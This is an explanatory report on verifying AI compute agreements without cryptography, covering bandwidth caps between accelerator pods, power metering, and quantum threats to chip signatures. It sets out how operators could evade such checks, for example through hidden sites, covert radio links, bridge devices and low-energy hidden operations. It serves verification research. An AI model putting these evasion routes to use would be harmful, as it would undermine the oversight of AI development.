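# AI compute governance mechanisms that use no cryptography

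## Governance goals, physical measures and public-key cryptography

AI compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware that runs it. Building one of the largest AI systems can occupy thousands of accelerators for months. Accelerators are chips designed for the arithmetic of AI, such as data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) names three properties that make this hardware easier to regulate. Large-scale computing is detectable because it needs buildings and a lot of power, excludable because states can restrict who buys the chips, and quantifiable because regulators can count arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since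 October 2022. However, Ansari found no independent technical check on developers' self-reported computing figures in the EU, the US or the UK.

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a finished model to produce outputs. The two leave different physical traces because accelerators that train a large model together must keep exchanging large amounts of data over the interconnect, the links between them. Inference needs little traffic beyond the chips that hold the model. A pod is a group of accelerators joined by fast links, typically one or several racks.

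The operator is the party that runs the chips, which may be a company or a state. Papers that borrow their vocabulary from computer security call the operator the "prover". The verifier is the outside party that checks the operator's claims, which may be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival government. The declared workload is the computing that the operator tells the verifier it has run.

A verifier can answer the same question in quite different ways. To establish where chips are, inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or the chips can attest to their own location by answering challenges from servers around the world. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes both of these methods. Inspectors need access to the building, while the remote method relies on a secret key inside each chip, and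 anyone who extracts that key can fake the chip's location.

### Seven goals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, gives the most complete overview of the field. It divides verification into four subgoals: checking that declared uses of chips are accurate (1.A), that those uses comply with the rules (1.B), that no undeclared large-scale use takes place in declared data centres (2.A), and that no large undeclared clusters exist (2.B). The paper describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle serve all four subgoals: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

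Based on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they judge that operators could probably circumvent the chip, network and sensor layers until much more research is done. The layers that depend on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state.

A finer division is more useful for physical measures, because a power meter and a bandwidth limit may serve the same subgoal in quite different ways.

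| Goal | What the verifier wants to establish | Counterpart in Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Find undeclared sites | No large group of accelerators exists outside the declared data centres | 2.B |
| Count and locate chips | The declared accelerators exist in the declared number and place | 2.B |
| Confirm that chips are off | Accelerators that should be idle do no computing | A special case of 2.A |
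| Cap cluster size | No group of accelerators with fast links exceeds an agreed number | None directly: a limit on hardware |
| Detect undeclared training | Declared chips are not training a model that the operator has kept quiet about | 2.A |
| Bound the amount of computing | Total computing stays below a ceiling, whatever its purpose | 2.A |
| Check which model or task ran | The declared model, data and code are the ones that ran, and they meet the rules | 1.A and 1.B |

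The goals differ in how much the verifier has to learn. It can confirm that chips are off without knowing anything about the models. To check which model or task ran, it must connect a physical event to particular weights, data and code, and two different models can produce similar meter readings.

A set of measures is also only about as strong as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues reason that an operator who wants to cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of discovery. Suppose that meters would catch undeclared training in a declared data centre 95 times out of 100, but that a search for hidden sites would succeed 20 times out of 100. The operator builds a hidden site, and the overall chance of detection is about 20%, not 95%. (The rule ignores small violations spread over several routes, which the authors acknowledge.)

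### What signatures do in current proposals

Many proposals for checking AI chips rely on public-key signatures. The signer uses a secret key to sign a message and publishes a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can make it without the secret key. This guarantee rests on a mathematical problem that ordinary computers cannot solve at the sizes in use. The problem in RSA is splitting a very large number into its prime factors. In elliptic-curve schemes such as ECDSA, it is undoing a kind of repeated addition on a curve. Solving the problem reveals the secret key, which lets a forger make signatures indistinguishable from genuine ones.

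Signatures have three uses in these designs. One is to identify the device. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys into its H100 accelerator, and the chip can issue an attestation, a signed statement about its own identity or state. Location checks also rely on signatures. Servers time a chip's reply to a challenge, and because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the responding device is nearby. Only the signature proves that this device is the chip in question. If the signature could be forged, any small computer in the right city could answer for an accelerator on another continent.

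Usage licences, which let a chip work only while it holds a valid permit, also depend on signatures. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call this offline licensing. The most detailed design that Ansari covers, by James Petrie, spreads thousands of small circuits over the chip. Each circuit counts down an allowance and halts essential logic when it reaches zero. A new licence from the regulator tops up the allowance, and each circuit checks the regulator's ECDSA signature against a public key hardwired into the chip. An operator who could forge that signature could issue its own licences and avoid the limit.

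Baker and colleagues propose that accelerators keep signed logs of their activity. The proposal relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip start only with approved system software, so that the verifier can trust the software that writes the log. An operator who could forge signatures could defeat this by signing altered software as though the approving party had released it, or by signing an invented log without changing the software.

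### Hashes and shared secret keys

Cryptographic hashing uses no public key and does not share this weakness. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Anyone with the data can compute it, but finding different data with the same hash is impractical. An operator can give a verifier the hash of a model's weights today and the weights themselves next year, and the verifier can then confirm that the weights have not changed.

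Two parties can also authenticate messages with a shared secret key agreed beforehand, for instance by exchanging it in person. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to check it. Because the receiver holds the same key, it could have produced the tag too. A tag can therefore convince the verifier that a reading came from its own meter, but it cannot prove to a third state that the verifier did not make the reading up. This is a real drawback between rivals, and one reason designers like signatures.

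Quantum computers weaken these tools far less. The best general quantum attack, Grover's algorithm, cuts the number of guesses needed to find a key to roughly its square root, so a longer key restores the security margin. The transition plan from NIST, the US standards institute, keeps its approved shared-key methods of at least 128 bits, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*.

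### How close a public-key break is

In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves the mathematical problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve keys. Running it requires an error-correcting machine, which uses many imperfect physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) to make each reliable one. Estimates of the machine's size have dropped quickly. In 2021 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits and eight hours. According to works cited in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026), Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits in 2025, and Paul Webster and colleagues lowered it to 100,000 in 2026.

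The lowest of these recent figures depend on the most optimistic assumptions about hardware. In October, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, most of whom work at the quantum-computer maker Alice & Bob, estimated in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days, and that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take about 29,600 qubits and one hour. Their "cat" qubits resist bit-flips, one of the two basic kinds of error, but the calculation requires a qubit to go about a hundred years between bit-flips, far longer than anything measured so far. If the interval is only an hour, they estimate 45,000 qubits for RSA-2048.

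For a different technology, trapped neutral atoms, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain et al., 2026) estimates that breaking the elliptic-curve key would take roughly 19,000 to 26,000 qubits and breaking RSA-2048 would take 67,000 to 102,000, depending on how much work runs in parallel. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026), led by Google Quantum AI, assumes hardware closer to what laboratories have demonstrated. It estimates that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits would break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. The team withheld the circuits for security reasons and instead published a cryptographic proof of the resources they require.

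These are all theoretical calculations, because nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break the keys in use.

Chips would be easy targets for even a slow machine of this kind. Babbush and colleagues distinguish attacks that must finish within minutes, while a transaction is pending, from attacks on keys that have been exposed for a long time. An attack on an accelerator's built-in identity key is of the second kind, since the key stays the same for the life of the chip. At one hour per key, a single machine would need about 14 months to break the separate 256-bit keys of 10,000 accelerators. An attacker would seldom need to break them all, because breaking the one key with which the regulator signs licences, or the maker signs software, would undo the protection of every chip that relies on it.

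In 2024 NIST standardised two replacement signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, that quantum computers are not known to break. As of mid-2026 it had not yet published a draft standard for another, FN-DSA, according to Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*. Most of the initial signature standards rely on structured lattices, and NIST wants alternatives based on other mathematics. In May 2026 it moved nine more candidates into a review round of about two years, according to Smith's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization* (2026).

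On 27 October 2026 NIST finalised its timetable for the old schemes. It will deprecate them after 2030, meaning users may keep using them at their own risk, and disallow them under its standards after 2035. Past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

ML-DSA signatures are large for small circuits on a chip. Cloudflare lists 2,420 bytes for a signature in the smallest version of ML-DSA, against 64 bytes for Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve scheme. A worse difficulty is that a cryptographic method built into hardware is hard to change. Ansari notes that when such a method is retired, the hardware has to be replaced.

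### Two definitions

A measure is *strictly physical* if it uses no cryptography anywhere between the event and the verifier's judgement. An example is an inspection in which the inspector counts the accelerators in a hall and carries the tally home on paper.

A measure *survives a public-key break* if it uses no public-key signature or key exchange that a quantum computer could break. It may still use hashes or shared secret keys. For example, a power meter would qualify if it tagged its readings with a secret key that the verifier loaded by hand before installation. If the meter signed its readings with ECDSA instead, it would not qualify, even though its sensor is physical, because an operator with a quantum computer could forge its signature on false readings.

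Post-quantum signatures meet the definition as long as the mathematical assumptions behind them hold. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions and is about as secure as they are. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of lattice problems, so a mathematical advance in solving them could break it even without a quantum computer.

### The physical measures and the evidence for them

Interconnect limits cap how fast accelerators can exchange data. In one version, the fixed set, a small group of chips has fast links within the group and only slow links to other chips. Power metering compares the electricity a site draws with what its declared workload should need. Sensors on an accelerator's supply lines record rapid changes in current, a side channel (a physical trace of computing) from which an analyst can try to infer what the chip is doing. Seals show whether someone has opened a rack or enclosure,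 but do not prevent it. Inspectors visit sites to count chips and examine seals. Outside observers use satellite images, heat and similar signs to look for undeclared data centres. Physically contained data centres combine walls, shielding and controlled cables so that data can leave only by routes the verifier watches. Several of these measures work best alongside re-execution, in which the verifier reruns a sample of the declared work on trusted hardware and compares the results.

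The evidence for these measures is very uneven. A calculation shows what a measure could achieve given certain inputs, such as a chip's energy use per operation, but it does not hold if those inputs are wrong. Laboratory tests produce real measurements, though usually on a handful of devices whose owner is not trying to hide anything. Simulations let researchers try thousands of cases, including hostile ones, but the results describe only the simulated data centre. A working prototype shows whether a device functions and how much it slows the chips down.

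Market and inspection records come closest to the situation that matters because they involve operators with money or security at stake, but they contain only the violations that somebody discovered. Design studies describe how parts might fit together and where they might fail, but they have no performance data. They include Baker and colleagues' six layers and Ansari's ratings of 20 hardware mechanisms, which he took from published literature rather than his own tests.

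Detection rates also mean little without the false-alarm rate, the share of checks on compliant operators that wrongly flag a violation. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a verifier that runs 1,000 checks a month on an honest operator will have about ten false accusations to investigate each month. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power data.

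## Calculating the bandwidth that training needs

An interconnect limit works only if training generates so much more traffic than inference that the limit can make training impractically slow while inference runs normally. Researchers have estimated this difference from published figures for model size, training speed and inference speed.

### Why copies of a model exchange gradients

Developers usually train a large model by running many copies of it at once, which is called data parallelism. Each pod holds one copy, and all the copies start each step with identical weights. Each copy processes a different batch of text and computes its gradients, one number per weight that measures how changing that weight would affect the model's errors. The pods then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy. Without this exchange, the copies would drift apart, and each would learn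 from only a small part of the data.

Inference does not change the model's weights. A pod receives a request as tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as numbered entries in a fixed vocabulary, and it sends tokens back. The reply does not depend on any other copy of the model, so copies in different pods can serve users without communicating. Within a pod, the chips have to exchange a lot of data during both training and inference, because each chip holds only part of the model. The bandwidth limit therefore has to apply between pods and leave the links inside them fast.

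### The formula and a worked example

In data-parallel training, the bandwidth that each pod needs in each direction is

B = (P × b) ÷ (H × T)

where P is the number of parameters (weights), b is the number of bytes per gradient, H is the number of steps between exchanges and T is the length of a step in seconds. Conventional training uses two bytes per gradient and an exchange after every step, so b is 2 and H is 1. Scher and Thiergart start from a simple arrangement in which a central server collects the gradients, averages them and sends the result back. The methods that developers use in practice, such as passing partial sums around a ring of pods, need more bandwidth per pod, so the formula gives a minimum for uncompressed gradients.

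The traffic for inference is the number of chips, times the tokens each handles per second, times the bytes per token.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate the bandwidth needed to train and run DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At two bytes per parameter, its gradients come to 1.34 terabytes (TB) per exchange. If a training step takes ten seconds, which they consider a reasonable order of magnitude, each pod must send 134 gigabytes per second (GB/s) and receive the same amount, about 270 GB/s in total. For inference, they use a throughput of about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, so a 72-GPU unit would handle 720,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, that is only 1.4 megabytes per second (MB/s).

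If a verifier caps traffic between pods at 1 MB/s, sending one set of gradients in one direction takes 1.34 million seconds, or about 15.5 days. The computing for the same step takes ten seconds. In a hundred days the pods could complete about six exchanges.

Scher and Thiergart did a similar calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 |
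|---|---|---|
| Calculated by | Scher and Thiergart | Sarbakysh and Moskvin |
| Gradients per exchange | 0.81 TB | 1.34 TB |
| Length of a step | 6.2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Training traffic, each way | 131 GB/s | 134 GB/s |
| Pod size | 128 GPUs | 72 GPUs |
| Tokens handled per second | 40,000 | 720,000 |
| Inference traffic | 85 KB/s | 1.4 MB/s |
| Training traffic ÷ inference traffic | 1.5 million | 93,000 |
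| Proposed limit | 125 KB/s | 1 MB/s |

The training figures are almost the same, but the inference figures differ by a factor of 17. Most of this gap comes from the assumed speed of inference. Scher and Thiergart scaled up results that Meta published for 16 GPUs, about 310 tokens per second per GPU, and warned that this extrapolation was a major source of error. The later estimate uses a speed about 30 times higher. Faster inference raises the lowest bandwidth limit that a verifier can set without interfering with honest work.

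### Setting the limit

A developer training across slow links could compress the gradients, or let each pod train alone for many steps between exchanges. Based on published experiments, Scher and Thiergart assume that combining these methods could make exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent. Training Llama 3.1 405B would then require exchanging 8.12 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s, instead of the 131 GB/s that conventional training needs. They suggested a limit of 1 megabit per second (125 KB/s) in each direction, which would still slow such training about 100-fold, but they present it as an illustration, not a final value.

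Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed limit of 1 MB/s is eight times the 125 KB/s cap. With the same two allowances, DeepSeek-R1 would need 13.4 MB/s. A 1 MB/s cap would slow this training about 13-fold, so a run that normally takes three months would take more than three years. A 125 KB/s cap would slow it about 107-fold, and the same run would take about 27 years. Longer gaps between exchanges would cut the traffic further, but they tended to produce worse models in the experiments.

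The tighter cap would also restrict inference. The 72-GPU unit needs 1.4 MB/s at full speed, which is more than either limit permits. Compression could solve this. Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could compress text to less than one bit per token, and at one bit the unit would need only 90 KB/s. If the operator trains with compressed and infrequent exchanges, the 93,000-fold gap between training and inference shrinks to about tenfold without text compression, or about 150-fold with it. A 150-fold gap still leaves enough room for a limit.

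*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives a more pessimistic view of the long-term value of these limits. It cites Google DeepMind work that cut the bandwidth needed for training by two orders of magnitude while the models performed about as well, and concludes that this undermines the premise of limiting bandwidth. This objection is stronger against limits that only replace the fastest links with ordinary ones than against limits set just above what text inference needs. A 100-fold saving brings DeepSeek-R1's requirement down to 1.3 GB/s, which is still about 1,300 times what a 1 MB/s cap allows. With an ordinary network cable at 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s), the same saving would leave training only about 11 times too slow, and a further tenfold improvement would nearly close the gap.

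Developers can also spread training over several pods with pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds a different group of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. These results are one list of numbers per token, with 16,384 numbers per list in Llama 3.1 405B, and the matching gradients travel back. Each list is much more data than a token but much less than a full set of gradients for the model's weights, so pipeline parallelism is harder to block with a bandwidth limit than data parallelism.

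Scher and Thiergart consider an operator that claims to run inference on 128 separate pods of 128 GPUs but actually trains one very deep model across all of them. They assume a narrow design with only 5,000 numbers per token. At 125 KB/s, the pipeline could process 12.5 tokens per second. A 100-fold allowance for compression and similar improvements raises this to 1,250, roughly 2,000 times slower than Meta trained Llama. At 1 MB/s, with the same allowance, it would be about 260 times slower. This margin could narrow over time, because the lists of numbers for each token grow more slowly than the models do, and the lists from sparser designs might compress well.

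### The fixed set and the maximum cluster size

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the fixed set in January 2024. In the version that O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues describe, the maker assembles accelerators into a pod and authorises each chip to connect at high speed only to the others in that pod. The chips test themselves for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they find any.

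O'Gara and colleagues contrast this with an adjustable cap, where each chip checks the identity of the chips it communicates with and refuses to connect to more than a permitted number, which a regulator can raise or lower. An adjustable cap suits operators whose permissions change, but it needs a trustworthy way to identify chips and deliver new limits. A fixed set has less need for these during normal use, but it complicates repairs, because chips in large clusters fail regularly. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether there is a secure way to replace a broken chip without also giving the operator a way to enlarge the pod.

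Scher and Thiergart's proposal keeps the small pod but puts the limit in the network equipment, so it would work with chips that operators already own. They chose pods of 128 GPUs because Meta used that many per copy of the model for most of Llama 3.1 405B's training. A pod of about ten chips could hold some of the best models of 2024, but larger pods run inference more efficiently.

A related mechanism limits cluster size and exempts small clusters from all other rules. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes this for accelerators that each sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor. By default, such a chip can communicate only slowly. To form a small cluster, the chips first establish which of them belong to it and check that their combined speed, in operations per second, is below a threshold. They can then use fast links among themselves but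 not with anything outside the cluster.

The threshold is a speed, so it does not loosen as chips get faster, whereas a limit of 128 chips would permit more computing with each new generation.

Petrie and colleagues suggest two ways of choosing the threshold. If rules apply to models trained with more than a certain number of operations, exempt clusters should be too small to reach that number even when an operator combines many of them over slow links. This calculation needs a safety margin because better algorithms will reduce the computing a dangerous model needs. The second way is to set the threshold no lower than the size of cluster that anyone can already build from unregulated chips, since a lower threshold would achieve little. They acknowledge that an operator could partly get around a size limit by building a system from several loosely connected networks, although they expect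 smaller networks to make it less capable.

### Three ways to impose a limit

The most permanent method is to leave fast external links out of the chip, or to disconnect them in the factory by blowing microscopic fuses, because software cannot restore a missing circuit. Chipmakers already sell accelerators with reduced links to comply with export controls. A fuse can slow a link, but it does so whether or not the chip at the other end belongs to the same pod. A hard-wired fixed set therefore also needs a physical arrangement that keeps the fast links among its own chips, such as closed wiring inside one enclosure. This arrangement must also cover the ordinary server processors, because data can travel through them to other pods, though more slowly. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, limits built into chips would probably take several years of research and need the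 manufacturers' cooperation, but would be more robust. They would not affect chips already sold, and nobody could loosen them if the rules changed.

A separate device that limits bandwidth is much quicker to introduce. Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment with a physical switch that sets the speed to either perhaps 1 megabit per second or 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors and cameras can confirm the switch's position without learning anything about the models, code or data. Scher and Thiergart rate this approach as highly feasible within two years. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that another group, Amodo, has built a prototype limiter for individual server trays.

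The assurance here comes from controlling the building, not from the chips. Scher and Thiergart note that a hidden radio link at about 500 megabits per second, similar to a 5G phone, could be enough for a pod to take part in distributed training. They suggest putting metal shielding around each pod to block such a link, and supervising the supply chain so that nobody substitutes faster equipment. The measure is easy for a state to accept because the state could replace the devices if it decided to leave an agreement, but this also makes the measure easy to abandon.

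Firmware, the low-level software stored on a chip or network device, can enforce a bandwidth limit without new circuits, and the regulator can update it as training methods change. But it has to resist tampering by an operator that owns the machine. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* groups firmware caps on bandwidth with hard-coded limits as the more robust option, but its discussion of usage licences warns that well-resourced actors might tamper with firmware. That warning seems more realistic for a dispute between states. Firmware limits also rely on signed updates, which require cryptography.

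Firmware is also limited in scope. O'Gara and colleagues note that network cards and switches can detect only the devices directly connected to them, so no single component has information about the size of the whole cluster. Management software does, but the operator controls it. They suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves a chip and controlling who receives the keys.

All three methods share a weakness. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could act as bridges between pods, because pods need to exchange only averaged gradients. Even if tampering with one device is expensive, the total cost may be modest compared with that of defeating a measure such as licences on every chip.

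### What the calculation leaves out

The limit does not restrict training that fits inside one pod. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. A pod of 128 running at 40% of that speed would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Newer chips are faster, and an operator could train smaller models or adapt existing ones much sooner.

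The formula also describes training in which every weight changes and most of the computing goes into changing them. LoRA trains a small number of values instead of the full set of weights, which reduces P and therefore the traffic. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, in which the model produces many attempts at a task. A smaller amount of conventional training then adjusts the weights according to how well the attempts did. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether bandwidth limits would prevent either method. Pods that only generate attempts need new weights from time to time, and a full set of weights is as large as a set of gradients, so the effect of the limits on reinforcement learning depends on how often the pods need new weights. Scher and Thiergart raise the same problem for training on text written by other models, where generating the text could take most of the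 computing.

Some honest inference needs more bandwidth than sending the tokens alone would take. While a model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. An operator may have one pod read prompts and another write replies, which requires sending the cache between them. The cache for a token is thousands of times larger than the token. Under a strict bandwidth limit, the operator would have to keep both stages in the same pod. A higher limit would allow the transfer but also leave more room for training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not include this caching in their estimates or test non-AI work such as weather simulation.

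Loading the model is the most obvious exception. At 125 KB/s, copying Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator turn the switch to high speed occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. Petrie and colleagues would average the limit over several days, so that a cluster could move data quickly at the start and end of a job. With an average limit of 1 MB/s, however, three days' allowance is 259 GB, about a fifth of DeepSeek-R1's weights at two bytes per parameter.

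Any period of fast traffic could also carry gradients, so the verifier needs to know what passes through. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that the operator first copy the weights to a server the verifier trusts, which checks them before sending them on. They also note that loading a model moves data in only one direction, while training needs traffic both ways. A device that allowed fast traffic only into the pod would let the operator load a model without letting the pod send gradients out at the same speed.

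## Calculating how much computing an energy meter can miss

A bandwidth limit does not stop a pod from computing as much as its chips allow. To cap total computing, a verifier has to measure something that every operation uses, most obviously energy. An electricity meter on the power feed can record total energy use without access to the operator's software or data. Baker and colleagues suggested multiplying that total by the chip's efficiency, in operations per unit of energy, and comparing the result with the number of operations the operator declared. They warned that the efficiency is hard to determine, but thought that a verifier might model it with small errors for any given workload.

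The operator, however, chooses the workload. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) derived an upper limit on how much computing a cheating operator could hide through that choice, as a share of the machine's capacity. They measured the inputs to this limit on Nvidia's A100, a data-centre accelerator introduced in 2020.

### Why one energy total fits many workloads

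When a bit in a chip's circuits switches between 0 and 1, the circuit charges or discharges a tiny capacitance. The energy of one arithmetic operation is roughly the share of the circuits that switch, times the capacitance per operation, times the square of the supply voltage. The operator controls all four things that change this energy.

Number format has the largest effect. Numbers with fewer bits need narrower circuits, and the chip can process more of them at once. On the A100, an operation on 32-bit numbers took 13.5 times as much energy as one on 8-bit integers. *FPnew* (2020) reports that a 16-bit operation took about half the energy of a 32-bit one on a manufactured, purpose-built arithmetic unit.

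Energy use also depends on the values of the numbers. Multiplying varied numbers switches many more circuits than multiplying zeros, and on the A100 this changed the energy per operation by a factor of 1.88. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) provides independent evidence for an effect of this size. It found power differences of up to 67% on an A100 that ran the same calculation on matrices of the same size. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the higher-power run was also about 4% slower, so it used roughly 74% more energy per operation.

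Fetching numbers from memory outside the chip takes more energy than reusing numbers already on it. Kimpson and colleagues measured a difference of only 4%, but they tested large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times. They expect much larger differences in work that mostly moves data. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* (2026) attributes most of the energy used in current processors to moving data and a tiny fraction to the arithmetic units.

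Voltage is the least certain factor. Running a chip's clock faster raises the energy per operation only because it needs a higher voltage. Kimpson and colleagues could not fix the clock speed on the computing platform they used, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5 based on typical voltage ranges. Tests on smaller accelerators confirm that clock speed matters. In *Pagoda* (2025), energy per operation was lowest at 0.7 GHz, well below the chip's default of 1.3 GHz.

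Across the combinations tested, the A100 used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, a 25-fold range. Many different workloads can therefore use the same total energy. A thousand joules is enough for 500 trillion operations at 2 picojoules each, or twice as many at 1 picojoule.

### Deriving the limit

The calculation rests on two assumptions. The *trusted meter* assumption is that the reading equals the true power draw, apart from random noise that averages out, and that the operator cannot forge it. The *trusted declaration* assumption is that the operator ran the declared work in the declared amount. The verifier cannot confirm the second assumption from the meter, so it needs a separate check such as re-execution, and some of those checks depend on cryptography.

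The energy the meter records is the sum of three parts: the number of declared operations times the energy each one uses, the number of hidden operations times the energy each one uses, and overhead. Overhead is the energy the chip uses for everything else, including leakage and cooling.

The verifier has only a range of plausible values for the energy the declared work uses and for the overhead. To avoid accusing an honest operator, it must accept any energy total up to the number of declared operations multiplied by the highest plausible energy per operation, plus the highest plausible overhead.

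A cheating operator does the declared work at the lowest cost in the range and keeps the overhead at its minimum. It can spend the difference between the accepted total and its actual consumption on hidden work, and it gets the most from that energy by choosing the cheapest operations the hardware offers. As a share of the machine's capacity, hidden computing is therefore at most

h × (e_high − e_low) ÷ e_hidden + ΔP ÷ (e_hidden × F)

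where h is the declared utilisation, meaning the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work takes up; e_high and e_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation; e_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation; ΔP is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead power; and F is the machine's peak speed in operations per second.

Hidden work also needs machine time. The declared work occupies at least a share h of the period, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format that runs g times as fast as the declared one, the second cap is

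(1 − h) × g

and the true limit is whichever cap is smaller. The energy cap rises with declared utilisation, because more honest work gives more cover. The time cap falls, because more honest work leaves less of the machine free.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A chip can perform 100 trillion operations per second. Declared operations use between 2 and 3 picojoules each. Hidden operations use at least 1 picojoule each and run at the same speed. Overhead is between 50 and 60 watts. The operator declares work that takes up 40% of capacity, or 40 trillion operations per second.

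An honest operator could draw up to 120 watts for work of that size, plus 60 watts of overhead, so the verifier must accept a reading of 180 watts. The cheating operator uses 80 watts for the work and 50 for overhead, or 130 in total. The remaining 50 watts can power 50 trillion hidden operations per second, half the chip's capacity. The declared and hidden work together take up 90% of the machine's time, so it can do both.

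| Declared utilisation (invented example) | Energy cap | Time cap | Most that can be hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| 20% | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| 45% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 80% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| 100% | 110% | 0% | 0% |

The worst case is at 45%, where the two caps meet. The declaration has to be trustworthy. In this example, an operator that skipped all the declared work would have 130 watts for hidden work instead of 50, enough to use the whole chip.

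### Measurements on the A100

To find the range of energy per operation for declared work, Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication in 60 variants, combining five number formats, two data locations and six kinds of values. They assume that the verifier can confirm the declared number format. For 16-bit numbers, the range is then 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

To find the overhead, they measured the power draw of an A100 in five idle states, from a cold card with no program loaded to one that had just finished heavy work. It drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. With a 5% allowance for errors in the chip's energy counter, the gap ΔP is 41.2 watts.

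They measured the energy used by hidden work by adding increasing amounts of it to a fixed ten-second window and recording how much the total energy rose. Dividing total energy by total operations would have overstated the energy per operation, because the chip draws its baseline power whether or not it does the extra work. Operations on 8-bit integers that were all zero used the least energy, 0.53 picojoules each. The calculation uses 0.51 picojoules, the lower end of the statistical margin.

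The A100's published peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and twice that for 8-bit integers. With these inputs, the operator could hide at most 1.16 times the machine's capacity, at a declared utilisation of 42%. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured at the declared 16-bit speed, while the hidden work runs in the faster 8-bit format. With the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached instead of the published peaks, the limit falls to 0.91.

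The worst case is close to ordinary use. According to Baker and colleagues, AI training commonly reaches around 50% of a chip's theoretical peak, and at that utilisation the A100 limit is still 1.0.

An operator might not be able to reach every favourable extreme at once, so Kimpson and colleagues also tested how much computing a real schedule could hide. They compared honest runs with runs that did the same declared number of operations using less energy and spent the saved energy on hidden work. A cheating run passed if its energy stayed below the honest average plus three standard deviations. The largest hidden load to pass was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, at a declared utilisation of 21.6%. The formula gives 0.72 for that utilisation, so the schedule hid a little over half the calculated maximum.

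The 0.41 counts operations and is a poor measure of useful work. The hidden operations used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. A realistic AI calculation in the same study used at least 2.5 picojoules per operation, and at that rate the same energy would support only about 9% of capacity. The hidden operations are still a problem for a verifier that wants to bound computing of any kind, because the meter did not reveal them.

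### What each added check contributes

The limit of 1.16 falls as the verifier gains information or accepts assumptions about the hidden work. Each row below includes the information and assumptions from the rows above it.

| Added check | What it assumes | Limit on hidden computing |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the declared number format | The declared work ran in that format | 1.16 |
| Observe clock speed and data location | The operator cannot influence the observation | Not calculated |
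| Re-execute the declared work | Trusted hardware uses almost the same energy per operation | 0.34 |
| Restrict the kind of hidden work | Hidden work costs at least as much as the AI calculation tested | 0.071 |
| Narrow the overhead range | The chip is in use throughout the period | 0.059 |

The verifier can re-execute the declared work on the same data and measure its energy use instead of allowing for a range. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the verifier's hardware and the operator's. Tests on three more A100s gave results within 2–3% of the first A100's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, but they did not measure how much energy use varies between chip models or cooling systems. If the difference were 0.2 picojoules, the limit would be 0.54 instead of 0.34.

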